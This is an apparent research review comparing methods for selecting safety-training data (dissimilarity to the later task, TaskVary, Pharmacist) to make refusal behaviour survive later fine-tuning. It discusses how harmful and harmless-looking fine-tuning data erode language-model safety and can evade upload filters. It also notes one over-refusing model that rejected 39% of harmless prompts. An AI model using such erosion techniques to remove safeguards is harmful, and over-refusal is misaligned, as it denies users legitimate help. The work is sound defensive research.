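Researchers who study the wording of refusals usually choose safety examples without looking at the data users will later train on. Hsiung and colleagues compared the two and report that safety training lasts longer when its examples are unlike those of the later task. Liu and colleagues then chose dissimilar examples in the same way, but their models were much less safe than those trained on randomly chosen examples. The conflict matters because a provider that knows its customers' data could easily apply this selection rule.

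### Comparing two examples

Each layer of a language model computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token in the text. In Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The last token's vector can carry information about the whole text because it depends on all the earlier tokens. Researchers therefore often use the last token's vector from the final layer to represent a training example, prompt and response together.

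Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors a and b agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, that a task example had the vector (4, 3), and that two safety examples had (3, 4) and (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The similarity to the task example is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for (3, 4) and (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28 for (4, −3). A developer who wants safety data unlike the task would keep (4, −3).

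In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used this measure to study why some harmless data weaken safety more than others. They scored examples from Alpaca and Dolly by their similarity to a few harmful ones, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time. Attacks succeeded 71.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the closest Alpaca examples, compared with 13.0% for random ones. For Dolly, the figures were 31.8% and 8.2%. The closest Alpaca examples were all lists or bullet points, so the vectors seem to reflect the format of an answer at least as much as its subject.

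The same ranking failed on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The 100 examples closest to the harmful ones led to an 18.3% success rate, while the 100 farthest led to 47.3%. He and colleagues got more consistent results by comparing gradients, because two examples with similar vectors can still push the model's weights in different directions.

### Choosing safety data unlike the task

Hsiung and colleagues compared the later data with the safety data, whereas He and colleagues compared them with harmful examples. Companies rarely publish the safety data behind their chat models, so Hsiung and colleagues had to align their own model. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B for three epochs on 52,000 conversations from UltraChat, a general instruction dataset, with safety examples mixed in. The safety examples used the 7,774 distinct prompts in the smaller version of BeaverTails. Llama-2-7B-Chat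 generated the responses, and the published samples are refusals followed by reasons.

For each later task, the researchers calculated every safety example's average similarity to all of the task's examples. The vectors came from a copy of the model trained on UltraChat alone. They then kept the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar examples, the same number of least similar ones, or a random selection. The four later tasks were:

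- Alpaca, with 52,000 general instructions
- Samsum, with 16,000 dialogues to summarise
- 100 list-style examples from Alpaca, harmless in content but known to weaken safety
- the 100 openly harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study

The table shows Llama-2-7B's harmful rate after alignment and after each later task, as judged by the BeaverTails moderation model.

| Safety data | After alignment | Alpaca | Samsum | List examples | Harmful examples |
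|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% | 79.0% | 75.3% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| 1,000 random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% | 77.0% | 76.3% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% | 74.3% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% | 72.7% | 66.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
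| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |

Sets of the same size produced almost equally safe models at first, so the gaps after fine-tuning reflect durability, but these gaps are small. With 5,000 examples, the least similar set beat the random one by less than 2 points on three tasks and lost by 3 points on the openly harmful data. Judging from the rates, there were about 300 test prompts, which gives a standard error of roughly 4 points for the difference between two models, so no single gap at this size is convincing.

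The most similar and least similar sets of 5,000 also share at least 2,226 examples, because there are only 7,774 to choose from. This overlap could hide part of the effect of similarity. The sets of 1,000 need not overlap, but on Alpaca the random set did worse than both of the others, which similarity can't explain.

The amount of safety data made a larger difference. Going from 1,000 random examples to 5,000 lowered the rate after Alpaca by 15 points. Expanding the 5,000 least similar examples to the full set by adding the 2,774 most similar ones lowered the rate from 39.7% to 32.3%. The examples the rule rejects were therefore still useful on this task, so the rule makes most sense for a developer who has to limit the size of the safety set.

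### Results on other models

Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment on four more models. Each cell gives the harmful rates with the 5,000 most similar, 5,000 random and 5,000 least similar safety examples, in that order.

| Model | Alpaca | Samsum | List examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 52.8 / 53.3 / 48.7% | 80.3 / 76.3 / 70.0% | 70.3 / 69.7 / 67.3% | 80.7 / 78.3 / 76.3% |
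| Gemma-2-2B | 76.0 / 71.0 / 68.0% | 81.7 / 79.7 / 76.7% | 75.3 / 70.0 / 69.0% | 82.7 / 82.3 / 75.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.7 / 66.3 / 62.3% | 64.7 / 63.7 / 58.3% | 64.0 / 66.3 / 51.7% | 89.0 / 86.3 / 85.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 72.7 / 73.7 / 70.3% | 53.7 / 51.3 / 49.3% | 75.3 / 74.7 / 73.7% | 74.3 / 72.0 / 67.3% |

Across all five models, the least similar set beat the random one in 19 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 3.3 points. This is much stronger evidence than any single gap, but weaker than 20 separate experiments would be, because several tasks share the same random safety set as a baseline.

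The gap between the most and least similar sets is larger, at 4.9 points on average, but it partly reflects a difference in safety that existed before the later fine-tuning. On Llama-2-13B and both Gemma models, the most similar sets already had harmful rates 5 to 9 points higher at that stage. The random and least similar sets started within a point of each other on these models, so comparing those two is fairer.

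On both Gemma models and Qwen3-0.6B, the 5,000 least similar safety examples gave lower rates than the full set of 7,774 after training on the list and harmful examples. One result on Gemma-2-9B calls for some caution because it reverses the usual effect of more safety data. After training on the harmful examples, the model's rate was about 86% with 5,000 random safety examples but 53% with 1,000.

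The reduction of up to 10.33 points claimed in the paper's abstract already appears in Hsiung and colleagues' 2025 preprint. Two comparisons give this number, both between the least similar safety set and the most similar one. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca with 5,000 safety examples, the rates were 27⅔% and 17⅓%, but only with SafeInstr, a method that mixes safety examples into the later data. For Llama-2-13B on Samsum, they were 80⅓% and 70% without SafeInstr. Compared with random selection, which a developer would otherwise use, the reductions were 5.7 and 6.3 points.

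The paper also reports a gap of 20 points, larger than the 10.33, for Gemma-2-2B on Samsum with 1,000 examples. For Llama-2-7B without added safety examples, the largest gap was 7.3 points.

The least similar set kept its advantage with two replay methods, SafeInstr and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment. With either method, it had the lowest or joint lowest rate among sets of its size in all 16 comparisons on Llama-2-7B. Some researchers recommend the opposite for the replayed examples themselves, choosing ones relevant to the task.

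### The conflicting result

Liu and colleagues call the rule TaskVary and use it as a baseline for their own selection method, Pharmacist. They tested it in the same GSM8K experiment that compared BeaverTails' safe responses with a refusal set, but aligned Llama-2-7B on only 5,000 of the BeaverTails examples or 2,500 of the refusals. The table shows the harmful rates after fine-tuning for TaskVary and for random selection.

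| Poison ratio | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, least similar | Refusals, random | Refusals, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.7% | 76.0% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 64.2% | 75.7% | 17.4% | 15.7% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 78.2% | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 43.7% | 45.2% |
| 30% | 68.7% | 76.4% | 56.6% | 57.4% |

With BeaverTails' own responses, the rule did 13 points worse than chance at a poison ratio of 10%. The same gap appeared on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. It was 8 points when the later task was AG News and 10 when it was SST2. The gap is too consistent to dismiss as the result of an unlucky sample.

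The model aligned on the least similar examples probably never learned to refuse reliably. The rule did 16 points worse even when the later data contained no harmful examples, so those examples are not the cause. The model's harmful rate also barely changed as the poison ratio rose from 0% to 30%. If the model had learned to refuse and then forgotten, it should have gotten worse with more harmful data, as the model trained on random examples did. Confirming this explanation would require testing the model before the later fine-tuning.

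The source of the safe responses is a better explanation. On the refusal set, the rule did about as well as random selection, with average rates of 29.3% and 29.5%. Hsiung and colleagues also used refusals, all from one chat model. BeaverTails' own responses are far more mixed in kind and quality. Because the vector comes from the end of the response, the rule may select from such a mixture by kind of answer when the developer meant to select by subject. If it favoured poor answers, the model would learn poor safety behaviour. This is less likely among uniform refusals.

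The instruction data may also matter. Hsiung and colleagues mixed in 52,000 ordinary conversations, which teach the model to follow instructions while it learns to refuse, whereas Liu and colleagues aligned their models on safety data alone. The lack of instruction data cannot by itself explain the 13-point loss, because the refusal experiment also had no instruction data and the loss disappeared. But this lack could explain why the rule brought no clear benefit in the refusal experiment.

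The two groups may also have measured similarity differently. Liu and colleagues report that the selection took about 20 seconds and used 0.73 gigabytes of graphics memory. But the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model need about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so they may have computed the vectors with a much smaller model or computed them beforehand. Hsiung and colleagues describe their selection rule in two ways, which can give different sets. In the text, they rank safety examples by average similarity to the whole task, but their formula selects examples separately for each task example.

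One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would align four versions of a model on the same BeaverTails prompts, using either the dataset's responses or a chat model's refusals, each with and without UltraChat. For each version, they would compare training on the least similar examples with training on random ones, using the same vectors to measure similarity, and repeat the training several times. They would measure the harmful rate before and after the same later task. If the rule failed only with the dataset's own responses, and the failure was already visible before the later task, the responses would be the cause. Until then, a developer who uses the rule should make sure the safety responses are of uniform quality and test the aligned model before fine-tuning it.

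### Narrow data and overlap

Hsiung and colleagues attribute their result to overfitting, in which a model fits narrow data too closely and does poorly elsewhere. They suggest that when the safety data resemble the later task, both activate the same pathways inside the model, so training on the task changes the weights that produce refusals.

Their first evidence concerns the variety within the later data. They grouped the Alpaca examples by their vectors and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 list-style examples from one group. The harmful rate reached 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for the 100 examples that He and colleagues' method had ranked closest to harmful data. In a similar experiment on Dolly, the corresponding rates were 68.7% and 52.3%. Narrow task data may therefore do more damage, but these experiments did not vary the safety data, so they can't show that similarity between the two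 datasets causes the extra damage.

The second piece of evidence comes from tracking Llama-2-7B's harmful rate during training on the openly harmful examples. After 15 weight updates, the rate was 83.3% with the 1,000 most similar safety examples and 78.0% with the least similar ones. After 20 updates, the gap had shrunk to 3 percentage points. In the main results for the same task, which correspond to 25 updates, the final rates were 76.7% and 76.3%. At best, using the least similar data slightly delayed the loss of safety.

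The explanation also doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of variety. Similarity scores were tightly clustered in the most similar sets and more spread out in the least similar ones. A more varied safety set might protect better even if it were no farther from the task. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing sets with equal average similarity but different variety.

Theoretical work on overlap offers less support than it may seem to. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed training on a user's task and a safety set at the same time. Their bound on the loss of task performance is

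G ≤ λ Σₓ D(x) · KL(μₛ(x) ‖ μₜ(x)).

G is how far the model's loss on the task is above the best possible loss, λ is the weight given to the safety data, and D(x) is the share of the safety data with prompt x. The KL divergence is between the safety data's responses to that prompt (μₛ) and the task data's (μₜ). The sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. If these prompts make up 2% of the safety data, each has a KL divergence of 3, and λ is 0.5, then G is at most 0.5 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.03.

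Under the theorem, more overlap between the safety data and the later task allows a greater loss of task performance. The paper also claims that more overlap leads to less safety, but its bound on safety has no term for overlap with the task. The theorem also requires identical prompts, whereas Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity between different prompts. In the accompanying experiments, the researchers used Orca, a general instruction dataset, in place of safety data and measured training loss instead of harmful answers.

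Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, doubt that overlap can fully explain the loss of safety. In their theory, safety is sensitive to a small number of directions in which the weights can move. Training on an unrelated task may at first move the weights at right angles to these directions, but the curvature of the task's loss gradually bends the path towards them. The movement in the sensitive directions grows with the square of the training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. Early in training, the damage therefore grows at least in proportion to

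κγ²t⁴,

where κ measures how sharply safety falls along the sensitive directions and γ how strongly the path bends. Doubling t multiplies this expression by 16.

If this theory is right, choosing safety data unrelated to the task may not protect the model for long. Springer and colleagues go further and say that better data curation cannot fix the problem, but their theorems do not establish this, because they start with an already aligned model and leave open whether different safety data would have given it a smaller κ or γ. Zhang and colleagues' models were safer after fine-tuning when explanations replaced stock refusals, so data can reduce the damage even if they cannot prevent it.

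### Keeping safety data private

Hsiung and colleagues advise developers to keep their safety data confidential, because an attacker who could read the data might build a similar training set and so remove the safeguards more effectively. They did not test this by comparing attackers with and without access to the data.

Their results suggest that keeping the safety data secret would add little protection against openly harmful fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B, the 100 harmful examples raised the rate to at least 64% whichever safety set the model had been trained on. Secrecy could matter more for a fine-tuning service that screens uploads, because harmless-looking data can pass the filter. But He and colleagues found harmless-looking examples that damage safety without access to Meta's safety data, so secrecy would block only one way of finding them.

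It is easier to see how keeping safety data private hinders outside researchers. Hsiung and colleagues built their own aligned models because they could not study the safety data behind commercial ones. The disagreement over their rule became known only because BeaverTails is public and Liu and colleagues could run the same kind of test. The audits that found label errors in BeaverTails and harmful preferred answers in HH-RLHF also needed the full data.

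People who want to keep a downloaded model safe would also be worse off without the original safety data, because they would need a substitute to mix into their own training data. According to Chen, Shen and colleagues, the bound on the loss of safety grows as the substitute's prompts and responses become less similar to the originals. In their experiments with Orca, the original data preserved the trained behaviour best. Of two substitutes with the same prompts, the one with responses from GPT-4, which had also written Orca's, did better than the one with responses from an older model. Orca is general instruction data, so these results give only a rough idea of how much safety would be lost by using a substitute.

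A fine-tuning provider can avoid part of this conflict by making the comparison itself. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that it keep several aligned models and choose the one whose safety data least resemble the customer's upload. Computing the similarities for one of their tasks took five to ten minutes on one graphics processor, though aligning each model took about ten hours on eight processors. The developer of a downloadable model can't make this comparison because it never sees users' data, and users can't make it either if the developer keeps the safety data private.

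## Algorithms that select the safety data

Developers usually don't know what task a model will later be fine-tuned on, so they can't choose safety data that differs from that task. They have to base their choice on the safety data alone. Many algorithms can pick a small training set out of a large one, but most aim to make models more helpful. In October 2025, Liu and colleagues published Pharmacist, which chooses safety examples to help models withstand harmful fine-tuning.

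### Selectors built for general quality

Several selectors for preference pairs use a quantity that DPO training provides for free, the implicit reward. For a prompt x and a response y, it is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the model after DPO, π₀ is the model before it, and β is a constant. The margin of a pair is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. A large margin means that the trained model clearly tells the two apart.

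Researchers disagree about whether to keep preference pairs with large or small margins. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, keep pairs with large margins, because pairs with small margins are more likely to be mislabeled. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep pairs with small margins, because a model trained with DPO learns more from them. Ignoring β, DPO scales a pair's gradient by σ(−margin), where σ is the logistic function, so the factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. Both groups report that training on a tenth of the data often works better than training on all of it.

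*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves out difficult pairs, which it identifies by training models on one half of the data and measuring the loss on the other half. Keeping only the easier half of one dataset improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, by 9% to 16%. Reversing the labels of the most difficult pairs did not help, so wrong labels were probably not the main problem.

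These criteria concern how well a model learns a pair now. They do not account for later fine-tuning, and a model may easily forget a pair that it learned easily. Leaving out difficult pairs could do harm if they include the ones the model forgets first. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training only on those vulnerable examples protected the model better than training only on the robust ones.

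General selectors can also fail on immediate safety. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) pooled 259,000 preference pairs from five datasets, selected 30,000 of them by different methods, and trained two small models on each selection. One method was DEITA, from *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023), which selects for complexity, quality and diversity. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over four sets of adversarial prompts.

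| Training pairs | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 38.5% |
| Random | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| DEITA | 17.1% | 32.4% |
| Highest scores from a reward model | 4.0% | 28.4% |
| Easy pairs (Gao and colleagues' method) | 8.4% | 21.1% |
| DOG-DPO | 3.4% | 22.8% |
| All 259,000 | 2.3% | 25.6% |

DEITA did about as well as random selection on these models but much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where one attack succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 6.5% for random pairs. This may be because harmful questions are often short and blunt, so a selector that favors complex instructions may miss them. The easy pairs worked well against attacks, but the 8B model trained on them refused 39% of the harmless prompts in one test. A general selector can therefore improve safety, but a developer cannot tell whether it will from its results on general instructions.

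### Two nested problems

Pharmacist includes a simulated attack in the selection itself. It assigns a number wᵢ to each of the N safety examples and turns these numbers into weights with the softmax function:

γᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ).

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. The method then solves

min over w of f(θ*(w) − α∇h(θ*(w))),

where θ*(w) = argmin over θ of Σᵢ γᵢ gᵢ(θ).

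Here, gᵢ is the loss on safety example i, h is the loss on a set of harmful answers, and f is the loss on a separate validation set of safe responses. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one minimisation contains another. The inner problem trains the model θ on the weighted safety data. Subtracting α∇h simulates an attack by moving the trained model one step towards giving harmful answers. The outer problem adjusts the example weights so that the model still gives the safe validation responses after that step.

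An exact solution would require training a model to the end every time the weights changed. Liu and colleagues replace that training with a single step of size η from a fixed starting point θ₀:

θ* ≈ θ₀ − η Σᵢ γᵢ ∇gᵢ(θ₀).

The algorithm then repeats four operations:

1. Reset the model to θ₀ and take one weighted step on a batch of safety examples.
2. Calculate the harmful gradient at the new point and take the simulated harmful step.
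3. Calculate the gradient of the validation loss after that step.
4. Use this gradient to update w.

After 20 epochs, the developer keeps the highest-ranked examples and aligns the original model on them in the usual way. The harmful set and the validation set each have 200 examples and share the same prompts, with harmful answers in the harmful set and safe answers in the validation set.

The starting point θ₀ comes from 200 training steps on the full safety dataset. These steps move LoRA away from its initial state, in which one of its two thin matrices is zero and the other therefore receives no gradient. At ten examples per step, they cover about 2,000 examples, whereas the alignment that follows takes 10,000 steps. Pharmacist therefore ranks examples by how one step affects a barely aligned model, which may be a poor guide to their value later in alignment.

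### The gradient and what the approximation removes

Let θ′ = θ* − α∇h(θ*) be the model after the simulated harmful step. By the chain rule, the derivative of the validation loss with respect to wⱼ is

∂f/∂wⱼ = ∇f(θ′)ᵀ (I − αH) ∂θ*/∂wⱼ.

I is the identity matrix. H is the Hessian of the harmful loss at θ*, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the harmful gradient changes as the model's parameters change. A change in θ* affects θ′ by shifting the point where the harmful step starts (I) and by changing the step itself (−αH).

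For the last factor, the derivative of the softmax is ∂γᵢ/∂wⱼ = γᵢ(δᵢⱼ − γⱼ), where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Substituting this into the one-step formula for θ* gives

∂θ*/∂wⱼ = −η γⱼ (∇gⱼ − ḡ),

where ḡ = Σᵢ γᵢ ∇gᵢ is the weighted average gradient. The full derivative is therefore

∂f/∂wⱼ = −η γⱼ ∇f(θ′)ᵀ (I − αH)(∇gⱼ − ḡ).

Gradient descent raises wⱼ when this is negative, that is, when training on example j lowers the post-attack validation loss more than training on the average example does.

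The Hessian term matters because it accounts for how much of each change to the model survives the harmful step. Suppose a model has two parameters, α = 0.1, and H is diagonal with entries 8 and 0. Then I − αH is diagonal with entries 0.2 and 1. Example A moves the first parameter by 1 in the safe direction, and example B moves the second by 0.9. If both parameters affect the validation loss equally, A scores higher without the Hessian term, 1 to 0.9. With the term, B scores much higher, 0.9 to 0.2, because the harmful step undoes 80% of A's change.

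Calculating the full Hessian H of a language model takes far too much computation, so Liu and colleagues treat the second-order term as a constant. Their final formula has (1 − α) where the chain rule gives (I − αH), which amounts to replacing H with the identity matrix. This removes the part of the gradient that bears most directly on durability, because the simulated attack then undoes the same proportion of every change, and no example can rank higher for teaching something harder to undo. The harmful data still affect the ranking through ∇f(θ′), which points towards repairing the damage done by the harmful step.

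The printed derivation also contains a mistake. In its first two lines, the second-order term multiplies the rest of the gradient, but the chain rule requires subtracting it. The final formula is still usable when α is below 1, because the factor (1 − α) is then positive and changes only the size of the update. At α = 1 the update disappears, and at α = 5 the factor is −4, so the formula would favour the worst examples.

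### A case with one parameter

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and higher values are safer up to θ = 2. The validation loss is f(θ) = ½(θ − 2)². The harmful loss is h(θ) = (θ + 1)², so harmful training pulls θ towards −1, and H = 2. Three safety examples have gradients of −3, −1 and +1. The first teaches safety strongly and the second weakly, while the third has a wrong label and teaches harm. Let η = 1 and α = 0.1, and let every wᵢ start at 0.

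All three weights are 1/3, so the average gradient is −1 and the inner step moves θ to 1. The harmful gradient there is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, and the simulated attack moves θ back to 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. The validation loss is ½ × 1.4² = 0.98, and its gradient is −1.4.

The factor (1 − αH) is 0.8. The first example's gradient differs from the average by −2, so ∂θ*/∂w₁ = −1/3 × (−2) = 0.667 and ∂f/∂w₁ = −1.4 × 0.8 × 0.667 = −0.747. For the second and third examples, ∂f/∂w₂ = 0 and ∂f/∂w₃ = +0.747. One outer step of size 1 gives the following weights.

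| Example | Gradient | Old weight | New w | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | −3 | 0.333 | 0.747 | 0.589 |
| Weak | −1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.279 |
| Wrong label | +1 | 0.333 | −0.747 | 0.132 |

With the new weights, the inner step moves θ from 0 to 1.91, the attack brings it back to 1.33, and the validation loss falls from 0.98 to 0.22.

The paper's formula would use a factor of 0.9 instead of 0.8 and change w by 0.84 instead of 0.747, but the order of the examples would be the same. With one parameter, the Hessian can only stretch, shrink or reverse the update. It can reorder examples in more complicated ways only when the examples move the model in different directions, as A and B did.

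### Results

Liu and colleagues tested Pharmacist in the same GSM8K experiment as the low-similarity rule, using it to select 5,000 of the 11,604 BeaverTails examples. Llama-2-7B's harmful rate, averaged over five poison ratios from 0% to 30%, was 61.6% with Pharmacist, 62.1% with the full dataset and 65.1% with 5,000 random examples.

They also tried two other models, two other tasks, and four alignment methods besides supervised fine-tuning: RepNoise, Booster, Vaccine and T-Vaccine. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations in every layer, while T-Vaccine saves memory by disturbing only the layers most important for safety. The table shows the harmful rates at a poison ratio of 10%. Unless otherwise noted, the model is Llama-2-7B, the task is GSM8K and the alignment method is supervised fine-tuning.

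| Setting | Full dataset | Random 5,000 | Pharmacist 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | 62.5% | 65.1% | 61.3% |
| AG News | 59.9% | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| SST2 | 59.0% | 66.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.4% | 63.7% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 61.6% | 57.6% |
| RepNoise | 67.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| Booster | 61.4% | 65.1% | 63.4% |
| Vaccine | 52.0% | 57.3% | 53.8% |
| T-Vaccine | 54.6% | 52.4% | 51.3% |

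Pharmacist outperformed random selection in all nine settings, by 3.2 points on average. The full dataset outperformed Pharmacist in six of the nine, most clearly on Qwen2.5-7B. The abstract highlights Pharmacist's improvements over the full dataset with RepNoise and T-Vaccine, but random selection also outperformed the full dataset with both. With T-Vaccine, random selection accounts for 2.2 of the 3.3 points Pharmacist gained, so most of that improvement came from training on fewer examples.

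Differences in task accuracy were small and inconsistent. The paper reports a 2.8-point gain over the full dataset on GSM8K, but the five accuracies for the full dataset average 11.6%, not the printed 11.0%, so the gain is 2.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B solved 60.1% of the problems after Pharmacist's selection and 64.4% after random selection.

If Pharmacist makes safety more durable, its lead over random selection should grow as the later fine-tuning data become more harmful. The next table gives Pharmacist's harmful rate on Llama-2-7B and GSM8K, with its lead over random selection in brackets. For the refusal set, Pharmacist chose 2,500 of 5,018 examples.

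| Poison ratio | BeaverTails | Refusal set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7% (4.0 points) | 2.2% (1.2) |
| 5% | 60.4% (3.8) | 15.1% (2.3) |
| 10% | 61.3% (3.8) | 21.4% (5.1) |
| 20% | 64.9% (3.0) | 37.3% (6.4) |
| 30% | 65.6% (3.1) | 53.4% (3.2) |

On BeaverTails, Pharmacist already had its full lead when the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, and the lead shrank slightly when they were added. The model may simply have been safer after alignment, but the researchers did not report its harmful rate at that point. The refusal set gives better evidence of durability, because Pharmacist's lead there grew to 6.4 points at a poison ratio of 20%. However, training on all the refusals gave lower harmful rates than Pharmacist at ratios of 5% and 10%.

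The researchers also tracked the harmful rate on 200 test prompts during later fine-tuning. It rose more slowly with Pharmacist's selection than with the random one. They cite the loss on the harmful training examples as evidence too, but interpret it in contradictory ways. In a figure caption, they say that a higher loss means more resistance to harmful data, while in the main text they report a lower loss for Pharmacist and call that resistance.

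### Cost and the size of the safety set

Supervised alignment took 3.03 hours on the full dataset and 1.28 hours on Pharmacist's selection, but choosing the examples took another 3.87 hours. Aligning a single model with the selection therefore took 5.15 hours in total, longer than using the full dataset. Each alignment saves 1.75 hours, so the selection saves time overall only once a developer has used it for three models. With slower methods such as RepNoise, which takes 9.96 hours on the full dataset and 4.30 on the selection, it saves time from the first model.

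Random selection saves just as much alignment time and takes no time itself, so the benefit of Pharmacist's 3.87 hours of selection is an improvement of three or four points over a random subset. Liu and colleagues suggest that other developers can download their selected data instead of running the selection themselves. But in their tests on Gemma and Qwen, they reran the selection with each model, so they did not show that examples chosen with one model suit another.

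The number of examples mattered more than how they were chosen. With T-Vaccine, going from 1,000 to 5,000 examples lowered the harmful rate by 13 points and raised alignment time from 0.3 to 3.08 hours. At 5,000 examples, Pharmacist was only 1.1 points better than random selection. Using all 11,604 examples took 7.27 hours and raised the harmful rate from 51.3% to 54.6%, but with plain supervised fine-tuning, the full dataset was still better than a random 5,000.

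### How stable the gain is

The step size α determines the strength of the simulated attack. The researchers varied it in the standard setting, where random selection gave a harmful rate of 65.1%.

| α | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate | 64.3% | 65.6% | 61.3% | 65.9% | 63.9% | 66.3% |

The rates show no consistent trend. They vary by 5 points, more than the 3.8-point gain over random selection, and that gain depends on 0.1, the value the researchers adopted. The rates at the other five values average 65.2%, the same as random selection. A weak attack (0.01) gave a worse result than no attack (0), so there is little sign that simulating an attack helps.

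The results at large α are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. At α = 1, the validation data should not affect the example weights, yet this setting gave the second-lowest harmful rate. At α = 5, the formula should select the worst examples, but the rate was only about a point worse than with random selection. Perhaps the code differs from the formula. If not, even reversing the ranking makes little difference to the harmful rate.

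Other settings affect the result similarly. Batches of 2, 5 or 8 examples in the inner step gave a rate of about 66%, while batches of 1 and 10 gave 58.7% and 61.3%. Varying the number of validation and harmful examples between 5 and 500 did less damage, with all six rates between 61.3% and 63.8%. The 14 alternatives to the standard settings in these three tests averaged 64.1%, one point below random selection.

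To choose the best settings, a developer would need to run the whole procedure many times and compare the results on different test prompts from those in the final evaluation. Otherwise, the lowest of several noisy results will look like an improvement. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2 points, not counting the randomness of training. The paper reports no repeated runs.

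The gain is probably not pure chance, however. The researchers seem to have tuned the settings on Llama-2-7B with BeaverTails. That tuning should not have favoured Pharmacist on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B or the refusal set, where it also beat random selection. Pharmacist plausibly has a real advantage of a few points over random selection, but the evidence for an advantage over the full dataset is weak.

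The softmax may be one cause of the instability. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) warns that the weights in this kind of selector can concentrate on a few examples, leaving the other weights so close to zero that they no longer rank the remaining examples reliably. Pharmacist keeps 43% of the dataset, so it needs a reliable ranking of ordinary examples as well as the best ones. The medical method adds a term to its objective to prevent this concentration, but Pharmacist does not.

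### What the chosen examples have in common

Liu and colleagues describe their chosen examples as high-quality and critical for safety, but do not break them down by subject, length or kind of response. Their released code includes instructions for running the selection but no description of the examples it picks. There are some clues in the method about what these examples are like.

Pharmacist favours examples whose gradients agree with those of the 200 validation examples, so the validation responses largely determine which examples it selects. The researchers attribute these responses to the same earlier work as their refusal set. If they are refusals too, Pharmacist may mainly be selecting BeaverTails answers that resemble refusals. This would help explain the lower harmful rate, since models aligned on the refusal set were much safer than those aligned on BeaverTails' mixture of answers.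 But Pharmacist also beat random selection within the refusal set, where almost every response should be a refusal.

The method could also be removing label errors. A harmful answer that annotators marked as safe pushes the model away from the validation responses, like the third example in the one-parameter case, and so gets a low weight. Zhu and colleagues' audit flagged 7% of BeaverTails' labels, and the method could easily drop that many because it discards more than half of the examples. If it mainly removes label errors, a label audit might achieve much the same result without a simulated attack.

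Pharmacist might favour stock refusals because of their large gradients, even though models trained on explanations were safer after benign fine-tuning. If the gradients of two examples point in the same helpful direction, Pharmacist gives the larger increase in weight to the example with the larger gradient. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed refusal produced gradients in a model's output layer about eight times as large as those from natural responses.

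Since the researchers have published the selected examples, anyone could count the refusals, harm categories and wrong labels among them and compare the counts with those for the rejected examples. If one trait stood out, they could then select 5,000 examples by that trait alone and align a model on them. A simple filter that worked as well as Pharmacist would take less compute and be much easier to understand.

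### Other selectors for safety data

Other researchers have applied bilevel selection to different data. SEAL, described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), and the medical method both rank the user's fine-tuning examples by how much they harm safety. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses bilevel selection to pick a single refusal for repairing a model after fine-tuning. A developer who releases open weights cannot rely on either approach, because both happen after release.

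Some other methods select data for safety training itself. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that training on 700 selected examples made reasoning models about as safe as training on the full set of 40,000. A filter based on Llama Guard needed 5,616 examples to get similar results, and a keyword rule needed 21,566. These results come from safety benchmarks, and the models were not fine-tuned on harmful data before testing.

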